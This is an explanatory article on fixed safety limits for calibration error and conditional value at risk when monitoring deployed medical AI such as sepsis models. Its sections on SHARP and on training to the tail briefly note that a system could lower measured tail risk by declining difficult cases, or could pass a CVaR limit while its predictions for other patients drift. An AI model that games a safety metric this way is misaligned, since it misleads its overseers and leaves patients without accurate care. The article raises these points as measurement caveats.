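# Predetermined safety thresholds for tail risk and calibration error in deployed medical AI

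## Monitoring a medical AI system after deployment, and the proposal for fixed safety limits

A clinical risk model is software that uses data from a patient's record to estimate how likely an event is, such as death in intensive care or an infection becoming dangerous. Developers test these models on past patients before hospitals start using them, and they mostly report average performance. Post-deployment monitoring compares the model's outputs with what happens to current patients. To set a safety threshold, the people responsible for the model choose a limit on some measure of performance before the model goes live, and commit to what they will do if the measure passes that limit.

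One recent proposal sets fixed safety limits on two measures, calibration error and conditional value at risk (CVaR). Calibration error is the gap between the risk a model predicts and how often the event occurs. CVaR, a measure from finance, is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. Medicine has no accepted limit for either, and most of the difficulty in the proposal is in choosing the limits.

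Sepsis is a good running example. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model meant to warn staff early. Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model scores each patient in the emergency department or in a hospital bed from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Epic counted 731 hospitals using it in August 2025. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. This cut-off is a decision threshold, which applies to one patient at one moment, unlike a safety threshold, which applies to the model as a whole.

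*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's performance on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Sepsis occurred in 2.2 per cent of encounters at one system and 7.1 per cent at another. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, even though every site had tuned the model on its own past patients. An alert threshold that suits one hospital may therefore be badly wrong at another. The study covers only the period just after each site switched the model on (two months at Emory), whereas hospitals use these models for years.

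### Drift, and why the ranking can survive it

Drift is a change after deployment in patients, data or care that alters how well a system performs. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the view of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, which sorts drift by what has changed:

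- Covariate drift is a change in the inputs. After a software update to a mammography machine, a breast-screening AI that nobody had touched recalled three times as many women.
- Target drift is a change in how often the outcome occurs or how staff label it. A hospital that adopts a new definition of sepsis will record a different number of cases from the same patients.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. Once people had vaccinations against COVID-19, the same infection carried a lower risk of death.

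In practice, the kinds of drift occur together, and a sepsis model can itself cause drift. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early enough to prevent sepsis, the record shows a high predicted risk but no sepsis, which makes the model look less accurate.

Whether anyone notices drift depends on what they measure. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUROC). For a sepsis model, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop sepsis received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing every predicted risk by ten would not change it. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines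 calibration as the agreement between estimated risks and the observed proportions of events, so calibration depends on the size of the estimated risks.

In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, a model gives 100 patients a sepsis risk of 20 per cent and the other 900 a risk of 2 per cent. The predictions are accurate at first, with 20 cases in the smaller group and 18 in the larger one. Then every patient's true risk doubles while the predictions stay the same. The model still ranks the two groups correctly, and the AUC barely changes, from 0.72 to 0.73. But if staff act only on predicted risks above 10 per cent, the 900 patients they leave alone now include 36 cases of sepsis instead of 18.

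In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four deployed systems in one large healthcare organisation, including a sepsis score and a score for deterioration in ward patients. In the first six months, the deterioration score's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks spread as widely as the real ones, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The AUC later dropped to 0.78. On this evidence, AUC does signal trouble, but late. Missing and late input data tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in patient demographics did, so the cause may lie in the hospital's computer systems and paperwork as easily as in its patients.

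### Chakraborty's proposal

In *Beyond P-Values*, a preprint posted in January, Chakraborty (2026) argues that a p-value or an AUC from the time of deployment describes a system under conditions that will not last. Chakraborty also argues that harm comes less from the average error than from drifting calibration, rare severe failures and the slow build-up of poor decisions, and proposes a measure for each of these three.

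The proposal uses the expected calibration error (ECE), tracked over time, to measure calibration. The ECE is the average absolute gap between each patient's predicted risk and the true risk for patients of that kind in that period. Nobody can observe a single patient's true risk, so analysts usually estimate the ECE by grouping patients with similar predictions. The proposal uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a tail level of 0.95 to measure severe failures. This first requires defining a loss, which is a number for how badly one patient's case went because of the system's output, such as the harm from a delayed treatment. CVaR at 0.95 is the average loss over the worst 5 per cent of cases, or the worst 50 patients in 1,000.

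Regret measures accumulated harm by adding up, across decisions, the difference between the loss that occurred and the loss under the best action in hindsight. Chakraborty gives the example of a system that keeps recommending surveillance for slow-growing cancers, which is right on average but delays treatment for the few patients whose disease speeds up. Regret is hard to monitor because clinicians never see what would have happened under a treatment they did not give.

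A toy simulation then illustrates two of the measures, ECE and CVaR. It follows a risk model for 12 months while the prevalence of the outcome gradually shifts. AUC stays near 0.83 throughout, but ECE begins rising after month 4, from 0.02 to 0.12, and CVaR at 0.95 rises from 0.08 to 0.28. According to Chakraborty, both have passed "predetermined safety thresholds" by month 6, and monitoring would flag the model as unsafe.

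The preprint neither gives values for those thresholds nor explains how they were chosen, although the caption to its only figure mentions a red dashed line for the limit. It also doesn't define the loss used to calculate CVaR, which makes a rise from 0.08 to 0.28 hard to interpret. These figures could represent a fraction of a death, a prediction error or a count of hours on some scale. The number of patients in the simulation each month is also missing.

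The simulation shows that AUC can stay flat while other measures worsen, though the ward example above shows the same thing with a few lines of arithmetic. It cannot show that month 6 was the right time to intervene, because that date depends on where the author set the threshold. The evidence from real hospitals is also weaker than it appears. Chakraborty describes sepsis models that lost calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic and left some patients with delayed care, but the reference for the delayed care is a 2019 paper, which predates the pandemic. Another reference credits Finlayson with *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, a 2025 article by Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues. Kopanitsa's measurements are better evidence for the general pattern. Chakraborty describes the preprint as a perspective and acknowledges that the framework still needs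 testing in real deployments.

### What the missing number decides

If ECE in the simulation rises in a straight line from 0.02 at month 4 to 0.12 at month 12, it rises by 0.0125 a month, and that rate determines when it crosses a threshold. The last column of the table assumes that the system handles 1,000 patients a month.

| Limit on ECE | Month of crossing | Patients seen since the drift began |
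|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4.8 | 800 |
| 0.04 | 5.6 | 1,600 |
| 0.06 | 7.2 | 3,200 |
| 0.08 | 8.8 | 4,800 |
| 0.10 | 10.4 | 6,400 |

Moving the limit from 0.04 to 0.08 exposes another 3,200 patients to a model whose predictions are off by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. The simulation provides no reason to prefer either value. On this line, ECE is 0.045 in month 6, so the unstated ECE limit must be below 0.045. If CVaR rose in the same way over the same months, its limit must be below 0.13.

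Many of the 3,200 patients exposed to the error were not injured by it, because it did not move them across a decision threshold and they would have had the same care anyway. The strictest limit is also not automatically the safest, because a low limit will more often take a useful system away from patients or send staff to investigate a small fault.

When an outcome is uncommon, a limit that looks strict on a scale from 0 to 1 can permit a badly miscalibrated or even useless model. In the ward where every risk doubled, the average gap between predicted and true risk is 3.8 percentage points, an ECE of 0.038. A limit of 0.04 would allow this, even with twice as many cases of sepsis as before among the patients whom staff leave alone. At the hospital in Wong and colleagues' study where 7.1 per cent of encounters involved sepsis, a useless model that gave everybody a risk of zero would have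 an ECE of 0.071 and would meet a limit of 0.08. The toy simulation's final value of 0.12 is higher than the rate of sepsis at any of the four sites.

### What a usable threshold has to state

A usable threshold specifies the measure, the patients and time window, the level, the alarm rule and the consequence. A hospital could not apply "ECE must stay below 0.04" as written, because it gives only the measure and the level. If any of the five parts is incomplete, people can decide afterwards whether the limit was passed.

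A fixed safety limit needs to specify how its measure is calculated. A sepsis model that runs every 15 minutes may score one patient hundreds of times, and analysts can count per hospital stay or per score. For the same model and patients at Emory, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 when they counted each stay once and 0.76 when they counted every score and checked whether sepsis followed at any time in the stay. Analysts face the same choice with ECE, and for CVaR they also need to define the loss and the tail level.

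Monitoring results also depend on which patients are counted. On Epic's advice, the four sites disregarded scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available, which excluded 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A monitor that covers only patients with a valid score would also exclude these cases, although a missing warning can harm a patient as much as a wrong one.

The window, the period or number of patients over which the measure is computed, matters almost as much as the level. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, describes a window of 2,000 patients that moves forward 500 at a time. A long window makes the estimate steadier but the response slower. In the straight-line example, if a hospital averaged ECE over the past three months, the average would reach 0.04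 at month 7.1 instead of 5.6, another 1,500 patients later. Outcomes also take time to reach the record. The delay was 3 to 14 days for the sepsis score in Kopanitsa's study and 2 to 8 weeks for a diagnostic system in outpatient clinics.

Researchers have declared models "validated" because the AUC was above 0.7 or 0.8, but Van Calster and colleagues object that such criteria "lack scientific underpinning". An ECE limit of 0.05 could easily become another round number chosen without a reason. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting two levels in advance, one for a warning and a higher one for action, and say that the figures depend on the clinical setting and the acceptable risk. They give no figures, which is reasonable for general guidance, but whoever writes the plan for a particular system still has to choose them.

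A hospital needs an alarm rule because the safety threshold applies to the true value of the measure, and the hospital has only an estimate. If it sees 1,000 patients a month and the true sepsis rate stays at 3.5 per cent, chance alone will produce anywhere from about 24 to 46 cases in most months. A rule that sounds the alarm whenever the estimate passes the limit will therefore raise false alarms, and one that waits for near certainty will raise the alarm too late. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for monitoring methods with explicit guarantees on both kinds of error. Current practice falls far short of this. The same paper cites a review in which only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had any plan for surveillance after deployment.

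The last thing to set is what happens when a system crosses a limit. Chakraborty suggests additional human review or a temporary suspension of the system's recommendations, while the COVID-19 models were updated when their miscalibration passed a threshold. Whether suspension is the cautious choice depends on the quality of the fallback, the care patients receive without the system. All four of Wong and colleagues' sites had used version 1 of the Epic model before they changed to version 2. If they switched back, they would return to a model that ranked patients worse at every site, with an AUC as low as 0.65 at one of them. Version 2's performance could decline somewhat before version 1 became the better option.

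## Conditional value at risk for patient harm

A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps the average loss among the patients who fare worst. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two sepsis systems and has scored the harm each does to each patient. The loss is 0 if the system's output did no harm, 10 if a late warning led to extra days in intensive care, and 100 if it led to death. With system A, 98 per cent of patients have a loss of 0, 1.6 per cent have a loss of 10 and 0.4 per cent have a loss of 100. With system B, 5.6 per cent have a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 0. The average loss is 0.56 for both, but late warnings lead to four deaths in every 1,000 patients with system A and none with system B.

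Value at risk (VaR) at a tail level of 0.95 is the smallest number such that at least 95 per cent of patients lose that much or less. It is 0 for system A, where 98 per cent lose nothing, and 10 for system B, where only 94.4 per cent lose nothing. A hospital that compared the systems on VaR at 0.95 would therefore choose system A, the one that causes deaths. At 0.99, VaR is 10 for both systems. It would still be 10 for system A if its worst loss were 1,000 instead of 100, because VaR marks where the tail begins and does not depend on the size of the losses beyond that point.

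Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the whole tail. Of every 1,000 patients in system A, the 50 with the largest losses consist of 4 who lose 100, 16 who lose 10 and 30 who lose nothing. Their losses total 560, so the CVaR for the worst 5% is 11.2. The worst 1% consist of 4 patients who lose 100 and 6 who lose 10, so the CVaR for that tail is 46.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
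| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 11.2 | 10 |
| VaR at 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR at 0.99 | 46 | 10 |

The two systems have almost the same CVaR at 0.95. When fewer than 5 per cent of patients have any loss, the worst 5 per cent account for all of it, so CVaR at 0.95 is the average loss multiplied by 20. This applies to system A (20 × 0.56 = 11.2). System B's CVaR is slightly lower only because 6 of its 56 harmed patients fall outside the worst 50.

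A tail level copied from finance may add no information beyond the average harm, because most patients come to no harm from a sepsis model. A bank's portfolio gains or loses something every day, so its worst 5 per cent of days are a true tail. Chakraborty uses 0.95 without justifying it. A level of 0.99 separates the two systems clearly, but it does so using only 10 of every 1,000 patients.

### Calculating CVaR when many patients have the same loss

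Many papers define CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss is at or above VaR, and Chakraborty gives this formula too. It produces the wrong value for system A at 0.95. VaR is 0 and every patient has a loss of at least 0, so the formula returns the average loss over all patients, 0.56. For system B it returns the correct value, 10, so system A would look 18 times safer in the tail. Changing "at or above" to "above" does not fix the error, because the formula then returns 28 for system A, the average loss of the 20 patients in 1,000 who were harmed.

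The formula works only when losses vary continuously, so that practically no two patients have the same loss. Many patients do have the same loss, mostly zero. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) gives the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of VaR and the losses beyond it. In system A, 30 of the worst 50 patients have losses equal to VaR and 20 have losses above it. The weights are therefore 0.6 on a loss of 0 and 0.4 on a loss of 28, which again gives 11.2.

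A safer way to calculate CVaR comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*. For a loss L and a tail level a, their formula is:

CVaR = the minimum, over all numbers c, of c + (average of max(L − c, 0)) / (1 − a)

One can read c as a reserve that the hospital sets aside for every patient. The reserve covers losses up to c, and at a tail level of 0.95 any excess over c is multiplied by 20 and added to the reserve. Raising c by one point adds one point to this total and subtracts 20 times the share of patients who lose more than c. The total falls as long as that share is above 5 per cent, so the best c is the VaR. For system A at 0.95, the total is 11.2 with a reserve of 0, 14.2 with a reserve of 5 and 17.2 with a reserve of 10. The minimum is at 0, and the calculation does not depend on how the analyst treats ties.

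Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to losses that take only a few values and to finite samples, such as hospital data. A written limit on CVaR should name their formula. Otherwise, two analysts could report values of "CVaR at 0.95" for system A that differ by a factor of 50 without either making an arithmetic mistake.

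### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". For patient losses they come to this:

- If no patient loses more under one system than under another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding the same amount to every patient's loss adds that amount to the risk.
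- Doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- The risk from two sources of loss together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. This is subadditivity.

CVaR has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity, and this failure can easily arise in a hospital. Suppose a sepsis model and a drug-dosing tool each cause a loss of 10 in 4 per cent of patients, independently of each other. Each tool has a VaR of 0 at 0.95, since it causes no loss in 96 per cent of patients. But 7.8 per cent of patients have a loss from at least one tool, so the VaR of the two together is 10. A hospital that used VaR to check the tools one at a time would find no risk in either. The CVaR of each tool is 8, and their combined CVaR is 10.3, which is less than the sum of 16. Because CVaR is subadditive, the CVaR of the tools' combined harm can't exceed the sum of the limits set on each tool.

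Coherence applies to losses that add up in the same patient. It does not prevent CVaR from rising when a hospital pools different patients. Suppose 10 per cent of patients in one ward each lose 10 points, and 0.5 per cent of patients in another ward of the same size each lose 100. Each ward has a CVaR of 10 at the 0.95 level, but the two wards together have a CVaR of 14.5. The worst 5 per cent of the pooled patients include everyone who lost 100 points, and the rest are patients from the first ward who lost 10. In the second ward alone, the rest of the worst 5 per cent lost nothing. Both wards would therefore meet a CVaR limit of 12, while the hospital as a whole would exceed it.

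In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control*, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) used radio antennas to test how designing a system around VaR instead of CVaR affects tail losses. A base station had to aim its signal at a user whose location it knew only roughly, and the loss was the share of capacity wasted. The target was to keep the average loss in the worst 20 per cent of cases below 0.25. A rule designed around a form of VaR missed that target in 53.4 per cent of 500 repeated tests, while a rule designed around CVaR never missed it.

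A simpler version of the experiment shows why. The user was 3 degrees to one side or the other of the estimated direction. The VaR rule disregarded the worst 30 per cent of cases, so once one side had a probability of 70 per cent, the rule aimed entirely at that side. The antenna figures don't indicate how large the effect would be in medicine, but the mechanism would carry over, so a clinical system tuned to VaR could neglect any group of patients smaller than the tail.

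### Choosing the loss

The comparison between systems A and B depends on the assigned losses of 10 and 100, which are a value judgement. At a tail level of 0.95, system A is worse only if a death counts for more than 8.5 times as much as the extra days in intensive care. If a panel set the ratio at 5, system B would look worse. At 0.99, system A is worse as long as a death counts for more than a longer stay. Because the tail level and the severity scale interact, a hospital cannot sensibly set one without considering the other.

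Hospitals often grade harm in ranks, such as 0 for none, 1 for temporary and 2 for severe. Ranks show which harms are worse, but not by how much. With these ranks, system A in the example has a CVaR of 0.48 at 0.95 and system B has a CVaR of 1, which reverses the result. This happens because averaging the ranks counts a death as exactly twice as bad as a longer stay, a weighting nobody chose that follows from numbering the grades 0, 1 and 2.

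In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 language models 901 socially sensitive prompts, none of them clinical, and scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. They combined the scores into one number between 0 and 1, converted it to a logarithmic scale, and used CVaR at 0.95 as their main measure. They describe both scales as only "ordinally meaningful", which means that the order of the scores can be interpreted but not the distances between them.

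The conversion keeps every answer in the same order but changes the comparison between models. The worst model's CVaR is five times the best model's on the logarithmic scale (8.40 against 1.69) and 1.3 times on the scale from 0 to 1 (0.998 against 0.772). Qwen3-235B has a worse tail than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the logarithmic scale but a better one on the scale from 0 to 1. The difference between those two is tiny on either scale, but if a safety limit fell between them, the scale would determine which model met it.

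A team that trusts only the order of its harm grades can still limit the share of patients who reach a given grade, for example to no more than 2 in 1,000 with severe harm. It can also use VaR, because changing the numbers assigned to the grades, while keeping their order, doesn't change which patient is at the 95th percentile. To use CVaR, the team has to ask people how many longer stays in intensive care would be as bad as one death, and patients and doctors may well give different answers. Those answers already account for severity, so a limit on the tail may count it twice.

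In *SHARP*, three language models judged the answers, and two of them were also among the 11 models being tested. Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the choice of judges. They also warn that a low score may mean that a model refused to answer. A medical system could similarly reduce its measured tail risk by giving no answer in difficult cases, unless the loss includes the harm of not answering.

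The closest attempt in medicine is Doshi's *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested three small language models from one family on 200 invented patient questions. The method searches each answer for phrases that could do harm if a patient acted on them, such as instructions to change a dose or mentions of high-risk drugs. Doshi weighted the phrases by hand, giving more weight to those that discourage a patient from seeking care than to those that urge it. An answer's score is the sum of these weights, adjusted for the answer's length. The models' scores differed most in the upper tail. Instructions about treatment appeared in 31 per cent of the largest model's answers and 2.5 per cent of the middle model's.

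The score does not depend on whether the advice was right. One question describes hours of chest tightness and shortness of breath and asks whether it is safe to wait at home. An answer that sends this patient to hospital gets a higher risk score because urgent language is on the list. Doshi acknowledges this and rules out using the score as a threshold for deployment. The score may help in choosing which answers a clinician should read first, but using it as the loss for a safety limit would penalise some of the best answers.

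The loss is meant to include only harm caused by the system's output, but some patients with sepsis die even when the warning is early. Hospital reviewers therefore have to judge what would have happened if the output had been different, which is harder than judging what the system wrote. If they count every death instead, the worst 5 per cent of cases will mostly be the sickest patients, and CVaR will vary with how ill the hospital's patients are.

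### Outcomes, errors and the simulation's 0.08

A team could avoid severity scales by using prediction error as the loss. However, the most obvious measure, the absolute gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the patient developed sepsis, 0 if not), can give a high CVaR even when every prediction is correct. Suppose every patient has a true risk of 5 per cent and the model predicts 5 per cent for each of them. Then 95 per cent of patients have a gap of 0.05, and the 5 per cent who develop sepsis have a gap of 0.95. CVaR at 0.95 is therefore 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.

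This measure mostly reflects how common the outcome is. Wong and colleagues' study included two sites with sepsis rates of 2.2 and 7.1 per cent. A model that gave every patient the site's sepsis rate as their predicted risk would have a CVaR of 0.44 at the first site and 0.93 at the second. A useless model that gave every patient a risk of zero would also score 0.44 at the first site. A hospital that monitored CVaR would get alarms whenever sepsis became more common and would learn little about the model.

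The other option is the gap between the prediction and the patient's true risk. A perfect model then has a CVaR of zero, as it should. But a hospital has to estimate true risk from groups of patients, and averaging over a group can hide the extreme errors that CVaR is meant to measure.

Chakraborty's simulation does not state which loss it uses, but we can narrow the candidates by working backwards from its CVaR figures, which rise from 0.08 at the start to 0.28 at the end.

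| Possible loss | What 0.08 would mean | What 0.28 would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the patient was harmed, 0 if not | 4 patients in 1,000 harmed | 14 in 1,000 harmed |
| Gap between prediction and outcome | At most 8 in 1,000 had the outcome after a predicted risk below half | At most 28 in 1,000 did |
| Gap between prediction and true risk | The worst 50 predictions in 1,000 were off by 8 percentage points on average | They were off by 28 points |

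The first row requires the correct formula. With Chakraborty's printed formula, a yes-or-no loss gives either at most 0.05 or exactly 1, so it cannot give 0.08. The second row would need either a very rare outcome or one that the model nearly always predicted, which is unlikely for a model with an AUC of 0.83.

The third row fits best. The simulation's calibration error is the average of this same gap, so if that average rose from 0.02 to 0.12, a rise in the tail average from 0.08 to 0.28 is plausible. This is an inference from a few numbers, and a clinical harm score on some unstated scale would fit as well. If the inference is right, though, the simulation used a quantity that can be calculated only in a simulation, where the programmer knows every patient's true risk. If a hospital applied the simulation's limit to real outcomes, even a perfect sepsis model would exceed it immediately.

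### How many patients it takes

Suppose the hospital has settled on the losses in systems A and B and computes CVaR at 0.95 over windows of 250 patients. The worst 5 per cent of a window is 12.5 patients, so each death, a 100-point loss, moves the estimate by 8 points. In system A, the chance that a window contains no 100-point loss is 0.996 to the power of 250, or 37 per cent. The estimate in those windows is typically about 3, although the true value is 11.2. Another 37 per cent of windows contain exactly one such loss and give an estimate of about 11. The remaining 26 per cent contain two or more and give about 19 or higher.

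With a limit of 15, the hospital would see a breach in about a quarter of windows even though the true value does not change. System A would look far safer than system B in more than a third of windows. At a tail level of 0.99, which separates the two systems properly, the tail of a window is two and a half patients. The hospital would need 748 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one 100-point loss.

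Language-model tests have the same problem. The 901 prompts in *SHARP* leave about 45 in the tail, and the uncertainty intervals of several neighbouring models overlap. Abhishek and colleagues therefore recommend sorting models into risk tiers instead of ranking them. Ranking the 11 models by CVaR also gives almost the same order as ranking them by average score, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

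An upper confidence bound is a cautious way to handle limited data. The true CVaR will lie below the bound with a stated probability, such as 95 per cent, and the system passes only if the bound, not just the estimate, is below the limit. A useful bound is difficult to calculate. Farzaneh and Simeone use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average when every value lies in a known range. Because it makes no other assumption about the distribution, the margin is very wide. For losses between 0 and 100 at a tail level of 0.95, with c fixed in advance at 0, the margin is 155 points for 250 patients, which makes the bound useless because no patient can lose more than 100. With 12,000 patients, the number of calibration samples in the antenna experiment, the margin is still 22 points on a true value of 11.2.

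Another method is the bootstrap. The analyst draws patients at random from the window, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, then recalculates CVaR. After repeating this many times, the analyst takes a high percentile of the results as the bound. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the bootstrap in a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit to deploy. The framework resamples whole patients instead of single records, because records from the same patient are not independent.

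The bootstrap can only redraw losses that the window contains, which is a serious weakness when harm is rare. In the 37 per cent of windows without a 100-point loss, no redrawn sample will contain one either, so the bound can never exceed 10, and System A would pass any limit above 10 with apparent confidence. Yet seeing no deaths in 250 patients is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a death rate of up to 1.2 per cent, and deaths at that rate would alone put CVaR at about 24.

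Chatrath and colleagues guard against this by requiring evaluators to fix the loss, the tail level, the limit and the confidence level before they see the results. Evaluators must also report the number of cases in the tail with the estimate and its bound. If the data cannot support a precise enough bound, the verdict is "insufficient evidence", and the limit does not change. If part of the loss is an assumption, such as how often a human reviewer would have caught the error, evaluators present the result as conditional on that assumption.

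The rule is sound, since a limit that loosens whenever data are scarce would be loosest for the rarest and often the worst harms. But Chatrath and colleagues wrote it for the decision to deploy, and they leave monitoring after deployment to others. In their clinical case study, on 750 questions about patient records, systems qualify by success rate rather than CVaR. Insufficient evidence blocks deployment under the rule, but a system already in use will keep running unless somebody has decided beforehand that this result should stop it. A small hospital might get that result every month for years. It could pool its data with other hospitals, lengthen the monitoring window, or choose a lower tail level, and it should make that choice before it sees any results.

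### Methods that promise to control CVaR

Some recent work tries to keep tail risk below a target rather than only measure it. It builds on conformal methods, which tune a system's settings on past cases to give guarantees that do not assume a particular data distribution. Conformal risk control, for example, keeps the average loss below a chosen level, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends it to CVaR using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. These guarantees usually require future patients to resemble past ones, so drift weakens them when a hospital would most want protection.

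Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, drop that requirement. Their procedure has one adjustable setting, such as how cautious a model should be, and keeps a running estimate of VaR. After each case it computes c + max(L − c, 0) / (1 − a), where L is the loss just observed and c is the current estimate of VaR. It makes the setting more cautious if the result is above the target and relaxes it if the result is below. It then updates its estimate of VaR using all the losses so far. Chen and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of losses within a fixed range, even one chosen by an adversary, the CVaR of the whole run exceeds the target by no more than a constant divided by the square root of the number of cases.

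Similar methods for the average loss close the gap much faster, in inverse proportion to the number of cases. The bound that Chen and colleagues prove also has a large constant. At a tail level of 0.95, with losses between 0 and 1, its main term is about 109 divided by the square root of the number of cases. This term stays above 1, and so rules nothing out, until about 12,000 cases, and it reaches 0.05 only after 4.8 million. These are worst-case figures, and the procedure may settle far sooner on ordinary data. Chen and colleagues tested it on toxic output from language models and on investment portfolios, but not on patients.

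The procedure would be poorly suited to sepsis alerts. Its proof assumes that the most cautious setting minimizes the loss, which is reasonable for toxic text because a model can decline to answer, but sepsis alerts have no such setting. A lower alert threshold means more needless antibiotics and more alerts that staff may ignore, while a higher one means more missed cases. The procedure also uses each loss to update before the next case arrives, but sepsis outcomes can take days to reach the record. And because the guarantee covers the entire run, it could still hold if a terrible month followed two good years. A hospital that wants protection in each time window would need a different guarantee.

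### What a tail limit may do to the other patients

Developers who know that a hospital will judge their model on CVaR have a reason to train it on CVaR, so that it learns mainly from its worst errors. In *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) split the CVaR of a prediction loss into calibration error and refinement error (how far the predictions fail to separate patients who have the outcome from those who do not). Each kind of error enters as an average over everyone, plus a term for the tail, minus a term for everyone outside the tail. They conclude that training on CVaR improves calibration in the tail but worsens it elsewhere.

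Despite the minus sign, a model cannot lower its CVaR by doing worse on ordinary patients. The average over everyone also contains the ordinary patients' errors, so those errors cancel and leave the mean loss in the tail. Training on CVaR does not penalize errors outside the tail until they grow large enough to enter it. The algebra therefore shows that a trade-off is possible, but not that it must occur.

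In their own simulation, the researchers generated 5,000 patients, a fifth of them with a disease, and trained one model on the average loss and another on conditional value at risk (CVaR). The expected calibration error over all patients was 6.44 per cent for the first model and 3.67 per cent for the second. Among patients with the disease, it was 21.08 and 7.53 per cent, though even a perfectly calibrated model would show a gap in that group because everyone in it is ill. The tail level was only 0.30, so the second model was trained on the worst 70 per cent of cases. Training on only the worst 5 per cent would give far less weight to accuracy for the other patients, and the researchers did not test this.

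Hospitals still face a practical risk if a developer retrains a model on the tail to bring it back under its CVaR limit. Predictions for the other 95 per cent of patients could then drift away from their true risks without changing CVaR, as long as each error stayed below VaR. Many of those patients may be close to the decision threshold, where an error of a few percentage points is enough to change who gets treatment.

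## Calibration error as a safety measure

A limit on calibration error also covers the ordinary patients whom a CVaR limit can leave unprotected. A model is calibrated if sepsis occurs in 10 per cent of the patients for whom it predicts a risk of 10 per cent, in 30 per cent of those for whom it predicts 30 per cent, and so on for every risk it predicts:

P(outcome | predicted risk = p) = p

The condition applies to all patients with the same prediction as a group, and those patients may have very different risks. In the ward of 1,000 patients described earlier, 100 had a sepsis risk of 20 per cent and 900 had a risk of 2 per cent, so about 38 would develop sepsis. A model that predicted 3.8 per cent for all 1,000 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. A calibration limit therefore also needs a limit on the AUC or some other measure of how well the model separates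 high-risk from low-risk patients.

To estimate calibration error, analysts sort patients into groups with similar predictions, often ten, and compare predictions with outcomes in each group:

ECE = the sum, over all groups, of (the group's share of patients) × |observed frequency − average predicted risk|

In the ward where every risk doubled, the gaps were 20 and 2 percentage points, which gives the earlier figure of 0.038 (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02).

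Chakraborty's ECE instead compares each prediction with the patient's true risk. For the model that predicts 3.8 per cent for everyone, the grouped ECE is 0 and Chakraborty's is 0.032, because the average prediction is right but every individual prediction is wrong. A hospital cannot work out the true risks from outcomes alone, because it will rarely have two patients with identical vital signs, blood results and histories. It could estimate the true risks with a second model, but it would have to assume that the second model was correct, and if so, it should use that model for its patients instead of the first.

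### How sample size changes the ECE

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and 1,000 patients, sorted into ten groups of 100, all have a true risk of 10 per cent. Each group should contain 10 cases, but chance will produce 7 in one group and 12 in another. On average, a group's count will differ from 10 by about 2.4. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, overcounts and undercounts do not cancel, and the expected ECE is about 0.024 even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

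| Patients in the window | Average ECE of a perfect model | How often it exceeds a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.049 | Almost always |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | About 7 times in 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | Practically never |

A fixed limit of 0.02 would thus reject every model at a small hospital, while a large one could apply it sensibly. ECE also depends on the number of groups. With 1,000 patients, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.017 with five groups and 0.033 with twenty. Fewer groups reduce the noise but let more real errors cancel within a group.

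Subtracting the noise does not correct the estimate. If the model predicts 13 per cent for these 1,000 patients, its true ECE is 0.03, and the estimate will average 0.035. Subtracting 0.024 would leave 0.011, about a third of the true error. The first 3 percentage points of drift raise the estimate by only about 1 point, from 0.024 to 0.035, so a small hospital's estimated ECE starts too high and responds slowly to drift.

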